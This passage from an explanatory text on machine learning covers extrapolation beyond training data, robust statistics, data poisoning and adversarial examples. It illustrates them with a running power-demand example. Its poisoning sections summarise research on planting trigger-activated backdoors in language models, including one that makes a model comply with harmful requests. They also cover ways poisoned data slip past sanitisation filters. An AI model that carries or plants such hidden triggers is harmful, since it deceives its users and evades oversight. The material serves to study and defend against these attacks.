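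They also show that not all classifiers have this problem. In a network built from bell-shaped kernels, every score shrinks to zero far from the data, so each of K classes gets a probability close to 1/K. Their formula gives a distance beyond which the probabilities must be within a chosen margin of 1/K. With two classes, the same kernel width of 5 °C and coefficient differences that add up to 10, each probability is within one percentage point of 50 percent for any reading more than 17.6 °C from the nearest training day. The theorem therefore guarantees a near-even split at 220 °C but not at 41 °C.

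### Why some networks drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) report what looks like the opposite in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They trained image and text networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as noisy or rotated pictures, or sketches when the training set contained photographs. They measured unfamiliarity by training a small separate model to distinguish the new inputs from the training data. The more easily this model could do so, the closer the main network's predictions came to one constant value.

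That constant was usually close to the best prediction possible without using the input. For a classifier, this is the overall frequency of each class. For the demand model under squared error, it would be the average demand, 1,000 MW. Networks that also predicted their own uncertainty predicted more of it as inputs became less like the training data.

Kang and colleagues examined, layer by layer, why networks tend to revert to a constant prediction for unfamiliar inputs. The weights of a trained network respond mainly to the few patterns that matter for the training data. An unfamiliar image contains less of those patterns, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constants added by the units dominate the output. In the networks they examined, these constants alone produced something close to the best single prediction for all inputs. There are exceptions, including adversarial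 examples, which are inputs deliberately chosen to cause an error. Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet predict when a network will revert to the constant prediction or how far.

These findings and the theorems about straight lines concern different kinds of unusual input. Xu and Hein and their colleagues keep the direction of the input fixed and increase its size without limit. Kang and colleagues mostly change its pattern while the size stays bounded, since a pixel can't be brighter than white. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images for this reason. The same ReLU network can give a small output for an unfamiliar pattern and a large one when that pattern is scaled up. Without added constants, such a network satisfies f(αx) = αf(x) for any positive α, so an unfamiliar pattern may produce an output of only 0.01, and the same pattern at a thousand times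 the size produces 10.

Rocha and colleagues give further reasons for the difference. Many large networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signal to a standard size and so cancel much of the effect of a huge input. They also point out that softmax outputs cannot diverge, but this is not very reassuring, since a probability stuck at 100 percent is just as wrong as a forecast that diverges.

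The demand model has one input, no normalisation layers and an unbounded output, so the straight-line results apply to it. Its input can be unfamiliar only by being too high or too low. In a model with hundreds of correlated inputs, an unusual combination of values could push the forecast towards 1,000 MW. That would be almost right for the mistyped 22 °C day, but in a real heatwave it would be 210 MW below the straight-line forecast and, like a clipped forecast, would look plausible.

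### Tabular foundation models beyond the range

No formula as simple as those above describes how a tabular foundation model behaves. Its behaviour depends on the context rows (the labelled rows it reads when it predicts), the preprocessing, and what the network learned from the millions of artificial tables in its pretraining. TabPFN-3's classifier is a partial exception. According to Prior Labs, it computes class probabilities as a weighted average of the labels in the context rows, so it works like a nearest-neighbour method with learned weights. The regression version doesn't use this step, so one has to run tests to find out how it behaves.

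In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a demanding test of extrapolation. They turned 100 school word problems and 14 problems from a mathematics competition into short programs, changed the numbers, and recorded the inputs and answers as tables of 2,048 rows. A table might contain prices, discounts and tax rates, along with the exact final cost. They split the rows into training and test sets in two ways, once at random and once with the fifth of the rows with the largest answers reserved for testing. A prediction counts as correct if it rounds to the right whole number.

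On the school problems, increasing the number of rows from 32 to 2,048 (four fifths of them for training) raised the accuracy of TabPFN v2.5 from 16.0 to 62.0 percent on the random split. On the split with larger answers, accuracy rose only from 3.0 percent to a peak of 10.5 percent at 512 rows, then fell to 8.2 percent at 2,048 rows.

Rounding to a whole number is a harsh standard, because a demand forecast that is 1 MW off would count as wrong even though the error would be negligible in practice. Cheng and colleagues therefore also report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average test answer, and negative for a worse one. With 128 rows, TabPFN v2.5 had a median R² of 0.999 on the random split and 0.76 on the larger answers, where it was the only one of nine tabular methods with a positive median. It follows the trend beyond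 the training answers but misses the exact rule. More data didn't help with the trend either. With 2,048 rows, its median R² on the larger answers fell to 0.28.

| Method, school problems, 128 rows | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, larger answers | Median R², larger answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2.5 | 39.5% | 7.8% | 0.76 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 5.2% | 0.0% | −4.06 |
| Five nearest neighbours | 4.7% | 0.1% | −4.03 |
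| Straight-line fit (least squares) | 17.2% | 14.7% | −0.76 |
| Quadratic polynomial | 42.0% | 38.0% | 0.94 |
| Search for a formula (PySR) | 81.9% | 76.1% | 1.00 |

The trees and nearest neighbours fail because, as derived above, they cannot predict outside the range of answers in their training data. PySR, a program that searches for a short formula to fit the numbers, answered every test row correctly in 72 of the 100 school problems. The tables therefore contained the necessary information, but TabPFN lacked a tendency to look for exact formulas. A general language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read the same tables as text and got 39.2 percent of the larger answers right on the 87 problems for which it has a score. It got all of these answers right on 32 of the problems and none right on 49, often with very large errors.

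TabularMath mostly tests models on unusual answers rather than unusual inputs. In the school problems, 96 percent of the test answers were higher than every training answer, but in 82 percent of the test rows every input was within its training range. The large answers came from combinations of inputs, such as a high price with a high tax rate. The benchmark therefore shows that these models struggle to predict an output higher than any in training from ordinary inputs, but it provides little evidence about how they handle an input far outside the training range, such as a temperature of 220.

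Near-infrared instruments shine light on a sample, such as flour, and record how much it absorbs at about a thousand wavelengths. A model then estimates the sample's protein or moisture content from these readings. *Tabular foundation models for robust calibration of near-infrared chemical sensing data* (Reiter, Cornet and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN-2.5 with older methods on 54 such datasets. The older methods included partial least squares (PLS), a linear method that first condenses the wavelengths into a few combinations and has long been the standard in this field. With preprocessing chosen for each dataset, TabPFN had the best average rank, 1.8, compared with 3.1 for ridge regression, another linear method, and 4.1 for PLS.

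Reiter and colleagues separately examined samples with unusual spectra, found in 48 datasets, and samples whose true content lay outside the training range, found in 23. TabPFN still ranked first on the unusual spectra, but its lead shrank. On contents outside the training range, the performance of every other method dropped relative to PLS, and TabPFN and ridge regression stayed closest to it.

CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, improved its rank slightly on the unusual spectra but was among the methods that fell furthest behind on contents outside the training range. This fits the way trees work. Each leaf gives a fixed value, which limits the error a strange input can cause but also prevents the tree from predicting a new extreme. The study reports only ranks and errors relative to PLS, not absolute errors.

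Tests with new populations have produced milder losses. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine models, including TabPFN-3, on data about loans, children's blood lead and voting. The people in the test data differed from those in the training data in region, poverty level or share of positive cases. The models' ability to rank positive cases above negative ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, dropped by 0.003 to 0.060. *Beyond IID* (2026), a comparison on 142 datasets, found that tabular foundation models stay competitive when the test data come from a later period, but do worse than tree-based models and conventional neural networks when the test rows belong to groups absent from training, such as a new hospital. Neither study inserted extreme values, so a model that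 does well in a new region may still fail on an input with a misplaced decimal point.

### What would justify extrapolating?

Training data alone cannot justify a forecast outside their range. Adding the term 0.02 × x × (35 − x) to the company's line gives a curve that stays within about 6 MW of the line between 0 and 35 °C, a difference too small to detect amid the daily variation in demand. The curve is 5 MW below the line at 41 °C and 814 MW below it at 220 °C. The records don't show which is right, so choosing between them requires an assumption.

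Rocha and colleagues name two conditions for reliable extrapolation. The model must be able to represent the true relationship exactly (representability), and the training data must determine which of the model's possible functions is the true one (observability). A ReLU network can represent |x| exactly, and if the training range includes the corner at zero, the network extrapolates with almost no error. It can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but it cannot infer the other 47 after training on three. TabularMath gives an example of the first condition. A least-squares line answered every test row correctly in the 14 school problems with a linear rule and none in the 19 with a quadratic rule. Cheng and colleagues had sorted the problems by which formula fits them, so the perfect score is partly a result of the sorting, but the zero shows the effect of assuming the wrong kind of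 rule.

Observability is the harder condition for the power company to meet. Demand may stop rising once every air conditioner is running at full power. If that happens at 38 °C, records from 0 to 35 °C won't show it, and even a better model fitted to those records would fail to predict it.

Rocha and colleagues argue that a model generalises outside its training data only if its structure matches the process that produced them. This seems too strict for short distances. Suppose the line has the right value and slope at 35 °C, and engineers are confident that the true slope changes by at most 0.5 MW per degree with each further degree. The error d degrees above 35 °C is then at most 0.25 × d² MW. At 41 °C that is 9 MW, which the company could easily accept. At 220 °C the bound is more than 8,500 MW, which is too large to be useful. An approximate model can therefore be good enough for a heatwave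 slightly beyond the record, provided that the limit on how fast the slope changes comes from knowledge of the grid and that no sudden change like the one at 38 °C occurs.

Such knowledge can also go into the model itself. Xu and colleagues propose that networks extrapolate well when their designers build the relevant nonlinear steps into the architecture or the input features, and their experiments on shortest paths and the motion of physical bodies support this. For example, the company could supply "degrees above 25" as a second feature, so that the model only has to learn the slopes.

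Distance from the training data can be a poor guide to whether a prediction is reliable. In one experiment, Rocha and colleagues used a wave pattern whose spacing changes with distance from the centre. With a model that had recovered the exact rule, they could show that the training data determined the answers to 56.3 percent of the distant test points. Groups of neural networks made confident errors on those points, and warning systems based on distance marked them as the most doubtful.

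## How do extreme or planted values in the training data change a model?

A typing error in the training records does more or less harm depending on how the fitting method combines those records, as even a plain average shows.

### One bad value

Five days had temperatures of 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24 °C, so their mean and median are both 22. If a clerk enters the 24 as 240, the mean rises to 65.2, while the median stays at 22.

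The statistician Frank Hampel introduced two measures of this difference, building on work that Peter Huber published in 1964. The *influence function* is the effect of a very small share ε of bad data, all at the value x, divided by that share. If T(F) is the estimate from the clean distribution F, and δₓ stands for data that all equal x, then

IF(x) = limit of [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε as ε → 0.

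For the mean, this is x − mean, which grows without limit as x does. For the median, its size is constant, and it is positive for values above the median and negative for values below it. The company's temperatures have a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 8 °C, so if they roughly follow a bell curve, that constant size is about 10 °C. If 1 percent of the archived readings are 220 °C, the mean rises by 2 °C and the median by 0.1 °C. If that 1 percent are 2,200 °C, the mean rises by 22 °C and the median still by 0.1 °C.

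The *breakdown point* is the smallest share of corrupted data that can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong. A single bad record can do this to the mean, so its breakdown point is 1/n, which is close to zero in a large dataset. The median of five values breaks down only when three of them are bad, and in large samples the median's breakdown point is about one half. No reasonable estimate of the centre can do better, because when most of the records are bad, they could be mistaken for the good ones.

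An estimate can be badly wrong before it breaks down. If 40 percent of the readings in the archive were 220, the median would be about 28 °C instead of 20.

### One bad record in a regression

Now let the company fit its line to five days with temperatures of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 °C and demands of 900, 950, 1,000, 1,050 and 1,100 MW. Least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors, gives the familiar slope of 10. Then the clerk enters the 30 as 300, and the fit becomes

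demand = 966 + 0.46 × temperature.

The forecast for a 41 °C day drops from 1,210 to 985 MW, and the forecast for a freezing day rises from 800 to 966 MW.

| Recorded temperature (°C) | Demand (MW) | Value on the new line (MW) | Residual (MW) | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 | 970 | −70 | 0.264 |
| 15 | 950 | 973 | −23 | 0.254 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 975 | +25 | 0.246 |
| 25 | 1,050 | 977 | +73 | 0.238 |
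| 300 | 1,100 | 1,104 | −4 | 0.998 |

A residual is the recorded demand minus the value on the line. *Leverage* measures how strongly a record can pull the line towards itself because its feature values are unusual. With one feature, it is

h = 1/n + (x − mean)² / (sum of all squared deviations from the mean).

Raising the demand on the bad record by 100 MW would raise the line at 300 °C by 99.8 MW. The line therefore passes almost exactly through that point, so the only wrong record has the smallest residual.

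A filter that deletes the record with the largest residual would therefore remove the 25 °C day. If the company refits the model and runs the filter again, the filter would remove the 20 °C day too and still leave the 300 in the data.

The Huber loss, a common remedy for outliers, is r²/2 for a residual r up to a threshold and grows only linearly beyond it. It works well when the demand figure is wrong. If the temperatures are correct but the clerk types 10,000 MW for the 20 °C day, least squares raises every forecast by 1,800 MW, while the Huber loss with a threshold of 50 MW raises them by 12.5 MW. It fails when the temperature is wrong. The correct line leaves the bad record with a residual of 2,700 MW, which gives a Huber loss of 133,750, while the nearly flat line above has a total loss of only about 5,200 across all five records. Minimising the Huber loss therefore gives a nearly flat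 line as well.

*Least trimmed squares* adds up only the smallest squared residuals, for example the smallest four out of five. The four correct days lie exactly on the line with slope 10, so their squared residuals sum to zero. No other set of four records lies on a single line, so the method recovers the slope of 10 and leaves the bad record 2,700 MW off the line, where it is easy to see. If the company keeps only about half of the records in the sum, the method can withstand nearly half of all the records being bad. Finding the exact solution takes a lot of computation because there are about 10¹³⁹ ways to drop 100 days out of 1,000, so software usually searches from random starting points and may miss the best set.

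The problem is usually less severe than in the five-record example. Suppose the company has 1,000 correct days that lie on the line, plus one record of 300 °C with 1,100 MW. That record has a leverage of 0.55 and halves the least-squares slope to 4.7, a large effect for 0.1% of the data. But its residual is now about 1,200 MW, so a residual filter would find it, and the Huber loss keeps the slope near 9.8. The Huber loss fails again if the temperature is more extreme. If the missing-value code −9999 is left in the temperature column for a single day with ordinary demand, even the Huber fit is almost flat.

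Robust regression loses useful information when the unusual record is correct. Suppose the original five days are correct and a sixth, at 41 °C, had a demand of 1,290 MW because air conditioners came on. Least squares raises the slope to 12.3 and forecasts 1,263 MW for the next such day. Least trimmed squares, set to keep five of the six records, drops the hot day and forecasts 1,210 MW. The hot day was the company's only evidence about heatwaves, and the method dropped it for the same reason that it dropped the typing error.

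### Several bad records can hide one another

A record's residual equals its distance from a line fitted without it, multiplied by 1 − h, where h is the record's leverage. For the bad record, the residual is 0.00156 × 2,700 MW, or about 4 MW. To find such records, the company could leave out each record in turn, refit the line, and check how far the omitted record lies from it. The bad record would stand out because it would be 2,700 MW from the new line.

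This check fails if the archive contains the bad day twice. When one copy is left out, the other keeps the line in place, and the distance falls from 2,700 to 4 MW. Statisticians call this *masking*.

Masking also affects the z-score, the distance of a value from the mean in standard deviations. If the standard deviation is calculated with n − 1 in the denominator, as is usual for a sample, no z-score among n values can exceed (n − 1)/√n. For ten values the limit is 2.85, so a cutoff of three standard deviations cannot flag any of them, just as it could not for the batch of five readings.

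In the temperatures 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 23, 24, 25, 60 and 220, the largest value has a z-score of 2.79, while the 60 has a z-score of only 0.24 and so looks ordinary. Deleting the 220 raises the z-score of the 60 to 2.62. A measure based on medians avoids this problem. The median is 22.5, and the median distance from it is 2.5, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.7 for bell-shaped data. The 60 is about 10 of these standard deviations from the median, and the 220 is about 53.

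### From accident to intent

Huber's 1964 model of bad data is a mixture,

(1 − ε)F + εG,

in which each record comes from the honest distribution F with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution G otherwise. G can be as strange as one likes, but chance decides which records are bad. The honest records that remain are still a fair sample of ordinary days.

An adversary who can see the archive and choose which records to replace can do more damage than random corruption. Suppose 50 of the company's 1,000 days were hotter than 33 °C. If 5 percent of all records are corrupted at random, about 47 or 48 of those hot days remain intact. An adversary who replaces 5 percent can replace all 50, and no method can then recover what they showed about demand in hot weather.

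When data have many features, an adversary can move their centre further without planting unusual values. Suppose there are 100 independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the adversary replaces 5 percent of the records with ones that have the value 1 in every feature. None of these values is unusual, and each planted record lies at a distance of 10 from the centre, the same as a typical genuine record, whose 100 small deviations combine to that distance. Yet each feature's mean moves by 0.05, and together these shifts move the centre by 0.5. Using the median of each feature instead of the mean increases the shift slightly, to 0.66.

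In 2016 computer scientists found practical algorithms for this case. The algorithms find the direction in which the data vary most. In the example, genuine data have a variance of 1 along the diagonal, but the planted records raise it to 5.7. The algorithms remove or down-weight the records furthest out in that direction and repeat until the data don't vary too much in any direction. For bell-shaped data with a known spread, the remaining error is at most a constant times ε√(log(1/ε)), however many features there are.

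This result is strong because it holds against an adversary who knows the algorithm, but it relies on knowing what uncorrupted data look like. A small group of genuine but unusual records, such as the days of a single heatwave, can raise the variance in one direction just as planted records do.

Simpler filters have no such guarantee. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents attacks designed to get past several common filters, including detectors based on nearest neighbours, on training loss and on the main directions of variation. Adding 3 percent of poisoned data raised the test error of a spam filter from 3 to 24 percent and that of a classifier of film reviews from 12 to 29 percent. Many earlier attacks, designed without considering defences, failed against the same filters. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022)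 explains that attackers can evade these filters because the filters rely on poisoned records lying far from clean ones, and an attacker can place poisoned records close to one another or optimise them to avoid detection.

The demand line is harder to poison without being detected. Adding 30 records of 35 °C to the 1,000 correct days, each with demand 100 MW too low, lowers the forecast for a 35 °C day by only 12 MW. The single record of 300 °C lowers it by 81 MW, but a simple range check would remove that record. Text classifiers have a feature for each of thousands of words, so small shifts can add up, as in the example with 100 features.

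### How much bad data is tolerable?

The breakdown point suggests keeping the share of bad data below some limit. This rule makes much more sense for a mean or a slope, where every good record pulls the estimate back, than for a *backdoor*, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger.

A small change to the demand model shows why. Let

demand = 800 + 10 × temperature + c × flag,

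where the flag is 1 on a few records and 0 on all others. If five flagged records have demands 200 MW above the line, least squares sets c to 200 whether the archive has 100 clean days or 100,000. The clean days all have a flag of 0, so they carry no information about c. Forecasts for days without the flag are as good as before, and a test on ordinary days would find nothing wrong.

Large language models behave similarly. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who can alter a fixed number of training documents and wants the model to behave normally unless a trigger phrase appears. They trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in its training data. The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce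 gibberish after the trigger, which is harmless and easy to measure.

With 250 planted documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, it did not work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. Even if cleaning guaranteed that no more than 1 percent of the largest model's training text was bad, that 1 percent could contain about 6,000 attacks of this size.

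Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, and its success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor in their tests. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poisoned and clean data, but they could not explain this relationship from three cases.

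A fixed number of poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, however much clean data surrounds them. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which clean data make a backdoor stronger. In their main experiment, a language model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, Qwen3-8B, on these lists alone, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists for other users to the training data, the copy gave German answers to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

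Longer training does not explain this. When trained on only the poisoned lists for the same number of steps, the model still gave no German answers. With 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, it gave German answers at most 4 percent of the time. In training sets of 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 59 percent when three in ten lists were poisoned and vanished when all or none were.

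Clarke and colleagues offer ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, as a possible explanation. When every training example is poisoned, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so it is impossible to tell from the data which one goes with the trait. The penalty then favours attributing the trait to the task. Clean examples contain the same task without the trait, so only the trigger can account for the trait.

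Invented numbers make this concrete. Give every example a task score of 1, and a trigger score of 0.3 if it contains the name and 0 if it doesn't. The trait is 1 in poisoned examples and 0 in clean ones. Fit

trait = a × task + b × trigger

with a penalty of 100 × (a² + b²). From 5,000 poisoned examples alone, a is 0.90 and b is 0.27, so a prompt that contains the name but sets a different task gets a trait of 0.3 × 0.27 = 0.08. With 100,000 clean examples added, a falls to 0.01, b rises to 2.70, and the same prompt gets 0.81.

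The effect also appeared in a small network that reads handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 training images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The network then read 9.8 percent of patched test images of other digits as 7. After they added 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4, that share rose to 60.5 percent.

The effect still required a minimum number of poisoned examples, and unrelated clean data did not produce it. Another language model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor from 100,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones, reaching 74 percent in one run. Even so, a company that tests a suspicious batch of data by training on that batch alone could judge it harmless, then create a backdoor by adding it to the main archive.

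The tolerable share of bad data therefore depends on the target. Five percent may be acceptable if the target is the average forecast and the company uses a robust method. For predictions on inputs that clean data hardly cover, the number of bad records and what they have in common with nearby clean records matter more than the share of bad data.

### Outliers among the context rows

A tabular foundation model uses the rows in its context as training data, without refitting. A bad row therefore affects predictions only while it is in the context.

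The developers of these models have tested them with outliers. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, which introduced TabPFN v2, gave each cell of a table a 2 percent chance of being multiplied by a random number between 0 and a maximum they call the outlier factor. They found TabPFN v2 very robust, unlike an ordinary neural network. *LimiX* (LimiX Team, 2025), the report on a competing model, repeated the test but found that TabPFN v2's error in regression rose rapidly as the outlier factor grew from 100 to 10,000, while LimiX's did not.

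Both tests come from teams promoting their own models. Neither description separates context rows from test rows, so the results may mix the effects of distorted examples with those of distorted test rows. Altering 2 percent of cells also affects a much larger share of rows. In a table with 10 features, 18 percent of rows would have at least one altered cell, and with 50 features, 64 percent would.

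Masking may explain part of the disagreement. TabPFN v2 standardises each feature with the mean and standard deviation of the context rows, and some of the copies whose predictions it averages first remove values more than 12 standard deviations from the mean. In the company's temperature column, when the outlier factor is large, the altered cells inflate the standard deviation so much that about nine in ten of them fall within this limit and are kept. Standardising then squeezes the ordinary temperatures together. Their standard deviation of 8 °C becomes about 0.05 on the standardised scale when the factor is 100, and 0.0005 when it is 10,000. Other copies also receive a quantile version of each feature, which keeps ordinary temperatures apart, so the size of the final error can't be worked out from these figures.

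Random mistakes in the labels seem to do less harm. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) tested TabPFN on artificial tables with two useful features and 14 irrelevant ones, and it still ranked the two classes well with up to 35 percent of the labels wrong. A simple vote shows how this is possible. If 101 similar rows each have a 65 percent chance of carrying the right label, the majority is right 99.9 percent of the time. Hu and Ghelichi did not test extreme feature values.

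### Deliberate changes to the context rows

An adversary would choose labels deliberately rather than at random. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, by researchers at Morgan Stanley, worked out how three of these models turn context rows into a class prediction, then designed changes to exploit this. TabPFN v2 behaves like a weighted vote in which a handful of context rows have most of the weight, and Mitra works similarly. TabICLv2 behaves as if it averaged the internal representations of each class's rows and chose the class with the nearest average.

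The changes had these effects on accuracy, averaged over 24 datasets. Without them, all three models were right about 88 percent of the time.

| Change | TabPFN v2 | TabICLv2 | Mitra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the labels of the most central rows | −3.7 points | −3.3 points | −2.8 points |
| Wrong labels near the boundary between classes | −1.7 points | −1.2 points | −1.5 points |
| Replace values with their ranks | −8.0 points | −10.1 points | −0.4 points |

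Any method may do worse when its data get worse, so the study also fitted ordinary models to the same altered rows. Flipping central labels and replacing values with ranks hurt TabPFN v2 and TabICLv2 more than a freshly trained neural network. Wrong labels near the boundary hurt the network at least as much as those two models. Replacing values with ranks hardly affected Mitra, which is explained by the fact that it already converts its inputs to quantiles.

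Hu and Ghelichi found that the network can tolerate a third of the labels being wrong. This is hard to reconcile with a few rows dominating the vote, unless the network spreads the vote over more rows when nearby labels disagree.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) compared attackers with different powers, none of whom could change the model itself. One could flip labels in the context, another could alter a few context rows to plant a backdoor, and a third could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows went into the context. A fourth could change only the row awaiting a prediction, which is evasion. The model had to tell malicious network traffic from harmless traffic, using 2,000 context rows. A backdoor succeeds when the model classifies malicious traffic with the trigger as harmless.

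| Attacker's power, on one of the two datasets | Measure | TabPFN-2.5 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip labels, 10% | Accuracy | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Flip labels, 20% | Accuracy | 98.9% | 88.2% |
| Plant a backdoor, 0.5% (10 rows) | Backdoor success | 95.9% | 99.7% |
| Choose genuine rows, 20% | Accuracy | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Altering ten rows therefore gave the attacker almost complete control over the predictions they wanted to change. Ordinary accuracy did not reveal the attack, since it stayed above 99.8 percent even when a fifth of the rows carried the backdoor. The main trigger was an extreme value, ten standard deviations from the mean, so a range check might catch it.

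The attacker who could only choose among genuine rows had no measurable effect. However, Nassiri and colleagues tested only one selection method, which favoured rows close to the opposite class, and both datasets were so easy that the models made almost no mistakes before the attack. An attacker who removed all the rows of one kind, like the one who replaces the company's hot days, might do more damage.

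Nassiri and colleagues trained XGBoost, the boosted-tree method they used for comparison, only on the clean rows. Its backdoor success rate of zero is therefore no evidence that boosted trees would resist the same ten altered rows in their training data. Earlier work that the paper cites did plant backdoors in XGBoost.

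## How can small changes to an ordinary input change the prediction?

A prediction can go wrong even when the training data are clean and every input value looks ordinary. The forged temperature of 26 °C moved the demand line's forecast by 40 MW. In a model with many features, much smaller changes can have a larger effect if someone chooses them well. In a decision tree, a change of a fifth of a degree can be enough to change the prediction.

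### Slopes and the Lipschitz constant

The effect of a small change is roughly its size times the slope of the model. The company's line has a slope of 10 MW per degree everywhere. A model with several features has a slope for each of them, and the list of these slopes is the *gradient*. If the slopes at an input x are w₁ to w_d and the features move by δ₁ to δ_d, then

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_dδ_d.

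The gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of one input. The model with the quirk near 22.3 °C has the same slope at 22 °C as the line, so its gradient there gives no warning. The *Lipschitz constant* takes in all inputs. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two of them:

L = largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs. L is 10 for the line and 15 for the small ReLU network that bends at 25 °C. If the quirk raises the forecast by 300 MW within 0.05 °C, L is about 6,000.

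A change of size r in the input can move the prediction by at most L × r, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant, so a small L guarantees stability. L is hard to compute for a large network, but a rough upper limit is easy to get by multiplying together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, calculated these factors for AlexNet, an image classifier. The factors for its eight layers of learned weights lie between 2.75 and 11, and their product is about 790,000. This product is only an upper limit on L, so its high value doesn't prove that the network is unstable.

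### Why many small changes add up

Suppose the company's reserve-plant classifier takes 100 standardised weather readings from across the region, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. If every reading changes by 0.1 standard deviations, which is 0.8 °C for a temperature with a standard deviation of 8 °C, each change shifts the score by 0.01, up or down.

Someone who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that all 100 shifts move the score the same way, for a total of 100 × 0.01 = 1.0. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel. The total then averages zero, with a standard deviation of √100 × 0.01 = 0.1. Random directions raise the score by at least 0.5, half of the worst case, about once in 3.5 million tries.

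If the score starts at −0.5, the classifier gives a 38 percent probability that the company will need the reserve plant. The worst choice of signs for the changes raises this to 62 percent and reverses the decision. Typical random changes leave the probability between 35 and 40 percent.

In general, if a model has d features with weights of size w and each feature changes by ε, the chosen changes move the score by d × w × ε and random ones move it by about √d × w × ε. The ratio, about √d, is 1 for the demand line, which has a single feature, 10 for the classifier with 100 readings, and almost 400 for a colour photograph of 150,000 numbers.

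Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that if the smallest change that flips a classifier's answer has size r, a change in a random direction typically has to be about √d × r to flip it, where d is the number of input dimensions. The theorem holds exactly for linear classifiers and, with slightly looser constants, for others whose boundary between classes is nearly flat.

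If r is the smallest change to an input that alters the prediction, an attacker who can pick the best change within m random directions out of d needs a change of about √(d/m) × r. An attacker who controls 1 percent of the directions therefore needs a change only about ten times the minimum. On four trained image classifiers, the average measured distance was within 10 percent of this formula for values of m down to d/100. A model can thus pass thousands of tests with random noise even though a small, deliberately chosen change would cause an error.

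### Trees jump at thresholds

A decision tree predicts a constant value within each leaf, so a small change to an input matters only if it moves the input into a different leaf. In the company's tree, the hottest leaf covers days above 33 °C and predicts 1,140 MW. If the leaf below it covers 30 to 33 °C and predicts 1,115 MW, a small rise in temperature past 33 °C raises the prediction by 25 MW.

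| Reading (°C) | Line | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 32.9 | 1,129 MW | 1,115 MW |
| 33.1 | 1,131 MW | 1,140 MW |
| 34.9 | 1,149 MW | 1,140 MW |

Between 32.9 and 33.1 °C, the line's forecast rises by 2 MW and the tree's by 25 MW. The tree's forecasts would still differ by 25 MW for two readings even closer to 33 °C, on opposite sides, so the ratio of output change to input change has no upper limit and the tree has no finite Lipschitz constant. From 33.1 to 34.9 °C, the tree's forecast doesn't change. Its gradient is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where it doesn't exist, so it can't be used to find where the tree is unstable.

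A decision tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees, so its prediction can change at many thresholds, rising at some and falling at others. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) looked for places where the output goes down and straight back up, or the reverse, as one feature rises slightly. They give the example of an admissions model that rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. They found such glitches in almost every published model they examined. In a breast-cancer model they trained, the predicted likelihood of malignancy fell sharply and recovered within a tiny range of a feature that normally signals malignancy. Three oncologists confirmed that this made no medical sense.

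Oscillations are better evidence of a fault than jumps alone, since a jump can be correct. A checking tool searched the inputs close to 2,200 test points of another published model and found 258 places where a small change flipped the prediction. The training data contained the same kind of flip in 35 of these places, contradicted it in 137, and had too few nearby records to judge the other 86.

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) estimated that, on large or complex datasets, a smaller change to the input is enough to change a deeper tree's prediction, and that adding more trees makes little difference once there are enough of them.

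### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly, after searching for a change that makes the model err. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the research back to 2004, when computer scientists showed that a few changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a linear filter without making it hard to read. Spammers were already misspelling suspicious words and adding words typical of legitimate email. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013, used gradients to alter malicious PDF files, which easily evaded the detectors tested.

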